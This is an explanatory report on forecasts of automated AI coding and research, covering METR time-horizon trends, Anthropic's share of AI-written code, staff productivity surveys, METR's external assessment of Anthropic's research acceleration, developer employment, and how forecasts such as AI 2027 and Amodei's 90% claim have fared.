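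The doubling time also comes partly from these surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was above its long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The doubling time is unaffected if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but it will be too short if they became more enthusiastic over those seven months and their estimates rose partly for that reason.

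The third method uses AI companies' revenue instead of uplift or the time horizon. Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but a forecaster still has to connect it to a level of ability. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold a year into the $10 billion range. At that rate, misjudging the revenue that corresponds to a given ability by a factor of ten would move the forecast date by a year. The growth also has to slow fairly soon, because three more years of it would take Anthropic's revenue from $10 billion to $10 trillion a year, about a third of US GDP.

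All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate groups, because the same people chose the inputs and ran them through the same underlying model.

### How the project's dates have moved

The project's medians became much earlier during 2026, although its forecasters also changed their targets along the way:

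| Date of forecast | Target | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Other medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Not given | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |
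| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 for all |

The superhuman coder, as defined in 2025, was a more demanding target than the Automated Coder. To meet it, a company had to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The *AI 2027* scenario took its name from the year its forecasters considered most likely for such progress, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

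Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028 for two main reasons. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In the simple calculation, this lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, without AI getting any closer to the original three-year horizon.

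The ranges around the medians are also wide. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

The November forecast was for a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Such an AI could presumably also do the researchers' coding. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's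 progress had roughly doubled in speed, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the research labour. Part of AI progress comes from using more computing power, so to double the total, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain, but it is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

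If coding uplift really were 10, Kokotajlo's simple formula would put the Automated Coder about one doubling away. Most of the project's other calculations gave dates in 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but extending the trend in self-reported labour uplift gave mid-2028.

The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the project's existing model many times and keeping only the runs that matched the project's reading of METR's findings, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Selecting the matching runs is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound, but such a poor prediction suggests the model may have been wrong in other ways, and the few runs that matched may not be a good guide to what comes next. The forecasters looked for explanations of the error but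 reached no strong conclusions.

### Why others expect slower change

In 2025 three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 2033 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. They disagreed partly about how long AI would take to go from doing well on a test to doing the job. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model started from the date when AI would do about as well as the best humans on a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for each remaining difficulty. One difficulty was working from a vague description without ready-made tests to check the code. FutureSearch's forecasters thought this would take 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while Lifland said 6 and Jurkovic said 3. FutureSearch's forecasters also allowed about 15 months for unforeseen difficulties, compared with Lifland's 5.5.

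METR's newer tests give some support to this concern. AI companies improve their models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a program can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on such open-ended tasks. Designing a good test is research rather than ordinary coding, so the result is stronger evidence against an early Superhuman AI Researcher than against an early Automated Coder.

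Greenblatt doubted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, mainly because it would require progress much faster than the trend. In autumn 2025, the METR trend pointed to a 50% horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, which he considered far short of automating research engineering. He also said that breakthroughs large enough to break such a trend seem to happen about once a decade in AI. This base-rate argument applies only to sudden jumps. The trend could also steepen without any single breakthrough, and the horizon had already reached about 12 hours by early March 2026.

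The most direct challenge to the extrapolations concerns the horizon an AI would need. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, by the programmer Steve Newman, compares two projects he worked on. In 2005 he and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, which was roughly one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. From 2011 he helped build Scalyr, a system for analysing records from complex web applications, which took about 100 person-years. That work included spotting patterns in a month's failures, choosing a change that would prevent a whole category of them, and planning a multi-year strategy.

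Newman argues that his skills from the first project would not have been enough for the second, and would sometimes have gotten in the way. Programmers also learn things during one task that change how they approach the next, and this learning is lost if a separate AI agent does each task and then forgets it. If he is right, going from one year of work to a hundred may be harder than the superexponential view assumes. He therefore expects full automation only when AI can lead projects of at least 100 person-years.

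When Newman wrote in autumn 2025, the horizon was about two hours, and he calculated that it would have to double about 16 times. That put automation around the beginning of 2035 if each doubling took seven months, or in the early 2030s if it took four. The bottom row of the table uses his very demanding threshold but starts from 40 hours in December 2026. It gives dates between August 2030, if the faster trend continues, and early 2034. These dates are for a 50% success rate on such projects, and Newman thought full competence might take a few years more.

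His threshold may also be too high for AI companies. One reader who researches language models replied that projects in that field usually take three or four months and rarely more than nine, so they may be easier to automate than software engineering in general. An AI company could then have an Automated Coder years before AI could run a project like Scalyr.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts much of the case for early automation but is less confident about what would follow. Five years after his outside-view estimate of 8% by 2036, he writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster. He still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the gains later, though it has not yet. He estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress did not keep accelerating.

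## How far has software development been automated by late 2026?

AI now writes nearly all the code at Anthropic, completes some tasks that take skilled people days, and probably makes the company's engineers much faster. But no company is known to have stopped needing its engineers. The United States still has about 1.7 million software developers, although it has become harder for young people to get these jobs.

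### How much code does AI write?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By September 2026 it was above 90%, according to a stock-market filing described in TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

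Other companies have given lower figures, but they are older and count different things:

| Company | Date | AI's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | More than 25% | New code, which engineers then reviewed |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | The chief executive's rough estimate for the company's code |
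| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged code |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 90% | Contributions to the company's codebase |

In 2024 Google's AI mostly completed lines that an engineer had started typing, while Claude now often writes whole files on its own. The Google and Microsoft figures also predate the wide use of coding agents, so they are a poor guide to those companies today.

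Anthropic is not typical of the software industry either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. AI's total share must be higher, because Claude Code is only one tool and developers can turn off the label that identifies its work. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

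Anthropic's figure for the share of its code written by Claude may be slightly too low. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's total output in 2024. In the third quarter, average output was 45 times the 2024 level, so even a remaining 10% would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. Engineers are presumably not typing several times as much code as before. Anthropic explains that its tracking misses some of Claude's work, and that the code not attributed to Claude includes some generated automatically by other software.

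The share of code written by AI is a weak measure of automation. Compilers have generated almost all machine code for decades, but programmers kept their jobs because they still had to decide what the programs should do. By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months but was still directing Claude's work.

Volume is not much better as a measure, because AI can write verbose or unnecessary code. Anthropic describes the eightfold increase as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and gives a similar warning about the 45-fold increase in its filing. The jump from 8 to 45 in a single quarter may also come partly from comparing a typical engineer with an average, which a few people running many agents can raise.

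The code does at least seem usable. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. They work for the company that sells Claude, but they also have to maintain the code.

### How long are the tasks AI can complete?

In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes on METR's software tasks. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling every 3.2 months. Starting from Opus 3 makes progress across the industry look faster than it was, because OpenAI's GPT-4 had done about as well a year earlier. Among the best models from all companies, the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to METR.

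By May 2026, METR had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check.

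Models did worse on tasks whose results people had to judge. They were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the tests of AI that models designed useful. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The four-month doubling time should therefore not be applied to them.

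Anthropic has tried to measure models' judgement in its own research. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, gave various models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's proposal better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

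In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but a model that replaced the researcher would also have to make the decisions that the researcher got right.

Data from ordinary work inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons than METR's tests do. In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the best models' scores on other benchmarks to estimate that METR's tests would show an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. This was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in similar data from Google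 (about 9 minutes).

Part of that gap exists because Naam compared the companies' models with the best models anywhere. When he used scores for the same models, the gaps were 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. The 26.7-hour figure was also converted from other tests rather than measured directly.

Critics also objected that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model's success rate falls with task length along the earlier example curve, with β = 0.6. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon about five times shorter. If 19% are impossible, the horizon is about 32 times shorter, a difference nearly as large as the whole gap for OpenAI. If more than 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% on tasks of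 any length.

So the 12-minute figure doesn't show that OpenAI's models can't do longer work. But real requests are often vague or impractical, and dealing with them is part of an engineer's job. For a manager deciding whether to leave an AI unsupervised, Naam's figures are probably more relevant than METR's.

OpenAI's own claim for its agents is fairly modest. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

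### Does AI make engineers faster?

The best-known experiment on this question is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

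Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. AI may well have helped people with less experience or simpler work. In an earlier experiment, developers using AI to write a basic web server finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues stressed that newer models might speed up even the experienced group, so their result is not evidence about the tools of late 2026.

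The more durable finding is that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

METR began a second experiment later in 2025, but by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

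An invented example shows how much missing tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total by 25%, from 20 hours to 15. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the experiment covers only the other six, and AI reduces their total by 8%, from 12 hours to 11. Random assignment can't fix this, because the developer withholds the tasks before the researchers assign any.

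In METR's second trial, developers who had also taken part in the first were about 1.2 times as fast with AI, and new recruits were about 1.04 times as fast. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, notes that METR called its result for the new recruits "very weak evidence". Both figures are probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

Records of developers' work don't require volunteers, but they can't show what would have happened without AI. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. Some of the time AI saves in writing code is therefore spent checking and fixing it.

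In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. If they overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times. This is only a rough guide, because the Anthropic staff were using a much better model for different work.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as everyone doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold,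 but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Brooks's arithmetic for better tools is one way to check such claims. If AI made people four times as fast at their whole job, it must have removed at least three quarters of the work. Typing code was probably never that large a share of an engineer's day, so AI would also have to do much of the investigating, testing and design to produce a gain of this size. Claude has done all three in some cases. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic estimated would normally take two to three days. But human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which limits the gain however fast Claude writes code.

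### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR tried a different approach and measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

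METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

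The estimate of 1.9 depends partly on how METR analysed the data; other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier figures were too low, the 1.9 estimate overstates the acceleration.

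It also matters whether progress sped up or jumped once, because only a lasting acceleration gives reason to expect faster progress next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in the rate otherwise, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. A year at 1.9 times the old rate yields about 11 months of extra progress. Even if that came in a single jump, it would be far below the ten-year minimum AI Impacts used in its study of discontinuities.

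METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

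Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted information that it said was confidential and could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still better evidence than the staff survey because people from outside the company examined the data, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the link between the acceleration and AI.

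The result matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. It also reaches the threshold if AI replaces its whole research workforce at a competitive cost.

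In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

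METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Three days before METR published the review, Anthropic stated in its amended stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. The available numbers are too close to the threshold value of 2, and too uncertain, to settle this. The threshold is based on the pace of AI progress, so a company could reach it while still depending on its engineers.

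### Could a company do without its engineers?

No company is known to have reached the Automated Coder level, at which it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To know whether it had, a company would need to compare what its engineers could produce without AI to what AI could produce on its own. Surveys and trials compare engineers who use AI to engineers who don't, and almost nobody has measured how AI alone performs on a whole company's work.

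The closest evidence is how often Claude finishes a job without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude graded the work, so 76% may be too high. At that rate, the chance of completing five such tasks in a row without help is about 25%, if successes are independent. A company without engineers would need another way to catch failures before building on them.

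Anthropic has also let Claude agents run a research project on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents did the technical work better in this case, though the experiment did not test most of what a company needs from senior staff.

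Anthropic and OpenAI both still describe people as necessary. According to TecStudio, Anthropic does not expect to be able to develop successive generations of its best models without significant human oversight. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These statements are weaker evidence against an Automated Coder than they might seem. The definition excludes only software engineers, so an AI company's researchers could still give instructions to Claude. A company that gets most of its output from AI might therefore reach this level without noticing, since it has no reason to test whether it could manage without its engineers.

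### What has happened to developers' jobs?

Hiring of software developers has been weak, though employment has not collapsed. In 2025, Indeed had about a third fewer American job advertisements for software developers than before the pandemic. Young developers seem to have suffered most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in payroll records that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers kept growing.

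Job advertisements were already falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't account for when the decline began. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5%, which made it more expensive to pay staff to build products that might earn money years later. A tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. In 2025, Congress reversed this for work done in the United States.

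The difference between young and old developers is better evidence for an effect of AI. The Stanford researchers compared workers in the same firms, so a general slump at a firm would not by itself produce the difference. AI is also best at the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give beginners. But companies that expect hard times often stop hiring beginners first, because that is easier than dismissing experienced staff.

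Employers can also cut hiring because they expect AI to replace workers, whether or not it can. In early 2025, experts thought AI would make developers much faster, but it slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial. A manager who shared the experts' belief might have left a junior position empty. Someone would then have missed out on a job that AI had not automated, and the employer might later have to reverse the decision.

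Students have responded too, with undergraduate enrolment in computer science recently falling in the United States after years of rapid growth. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students did not cause the fall. Graduate programmes in computing have also lost students, but tighter visa rules probably explain part of that loss because these programmes rely heavily on foreign students.

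Enrolment shows what students expect from the job market, and they have been wrong before. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2006, although no AI could yet write useful software. Many of the students who stayed away missed a long boom in computing jobs.

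## Which forecasts of AI progress have come closest?

The forecasts of AI progress that have come closest so far mostly extrapolated from recent measurements, though their forecasters had several trends to choose from. In 2022, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while two prominent forecasts from spring 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred.

### The 2022 tournament

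In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on a particular risk, such as AI, climate change or nuclear war. Others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

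Four of these were about what AI would achieve, and both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
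| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four, so together they probably favour the experts' view by a ratio closer to that of a single outcome, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1.

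Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

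The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about a year after the report came out.

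A 60% forecast is hardly wrong when the event happens, but the experts probably didn't expect it so soon. A 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have given the first year less than that. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

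Murphy and colleagues noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has also begun to forecast METR's time horizon. Those forecasts should be ones that can be checked much sooner than 2040.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of those company heads, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months". Within twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He gave no probability for either forecast, though earlier in the talk he had said he was 70 or 80% confident of a much larger claim, that AI would come to resemble a country of geniuses in a data centre.

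Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as that work remained. His forecast was therefore only about the first of the five levels, the share of code that AI writes.

Amodei didn't say whose code his 90% prediction covered. The most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the prediction on that basis about seven months later. It estimated that AI had written around 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had meanwhile said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams".

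Redwood Research acknowledged that the share might be near 90% counting every useful script, including those staff ran once and threw away. Both figures could be right. For example, if people wrote 100 lines and kept them all, while AI wrote 900 lines and people kept 100 of those, AI would have written 90% of all the code but only half of the code that was kept.

By Anthropic's count of merged code, Claude's share passed 90% between May and September 2026, 8 to 12 months after Amodei's window ended. Even the 30% margin that Fye and colleagues allowed would have extended the deadline only to early November 2025. The true date may be somewhat earlier, since the count misses some of Claude's work. In January 2026, Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny wrote on X that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI (reported in Fortune, 2026). Four months later Anthropic put the figure at more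 than 80%, so he was probably speaking loosely or counting differently.

Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months, which was much closer but may still have been slightly early. It interpreted Amodei's wording as a 65% chance of success within six months, and guessed that its own forecast would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit advantage means giving twice the probability to what happened, so if Amodei gave 35% to missing the deadline, a forecaster with that advantage gave about 70%. That difference on one forecast is weak evidence about who will be right next time.

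The forecast had not come true for the industry as a whole by its deadline. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached this conclusion after six months, but added that measuring the share of code written by AI across many companies would be extremely hard. A columnist at The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year after it was made. Its writer had expected the forecast to look laughable, but he thought AI probably was producing at least 90% of the lines of code written that day. This was his impression, and AI's share of the lines written may be much higher than its share of the lines kept. Nobody has a reliable count for the industry, so it isn't clear whether the forecast has come true late.

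### *AI 2027* against events

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, contained many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated the pace of each predicted change relative to the forecast. A change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six, for example, had a pace of 50%. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

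For the February figure, they grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered less informative. The choice of averaging method therefore affected the result at least as much as five months of new data did.

AI 2027's worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI has to fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score was 72% when the scenario was written, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what it predicted. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey also overestimated progress on the test, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%.

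Financial forecasts had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and the survey's respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. But OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, rather than by June as forecast.

Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 104% of the pace in a central version of the forecasters' April 2025 model, which looks like the most accurate forecast of the group. However, the graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed readers a faster curve. Progress ran at only 66% of that curve's pace, which is the fairer figure for judging what the forecasters published.

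Naam compared the scenario with work inside AI companies, also at 80% success. The scenario's implied horizon was 111 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as the one in Google's. Impossible tasks in the companies' data could explain part of these gaps. Even so, a forecast that is nearly right about METR's tests can still be far too optimistic about everyday requests.

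In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

The scenario was also faster than its forecasters' medians. It had coding fully automated about 21 months after publication, while Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, roughly three times as far away. Progress on these early measures was 65–75% as fast as in the scenario, which is about twice the pace his median implied, if these measures are any guide to when coding will be automated.

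### The acceleration in November

In that February review, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, based on a 1.7-fold figure they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

In their own August model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. The miss matters because AI's contribution to research is one of the model's central quantities.

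How badly the forecast missed depends on how much AI has sped up progress, which nobody has measured directly. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes progress only about 1.24 times as fast. At the high end of the range, 3 times, the figure for AI alone is 2.6. The model might have assigned quite a high probability to the 1.24 figure. Also, if a forecaster gives many different events a 4% chance, about one in 25 of them should happen.

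### How long a task by the end of 2026?

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. She started from METR's trend since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and raised the figure to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

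Seven weeks later, after METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

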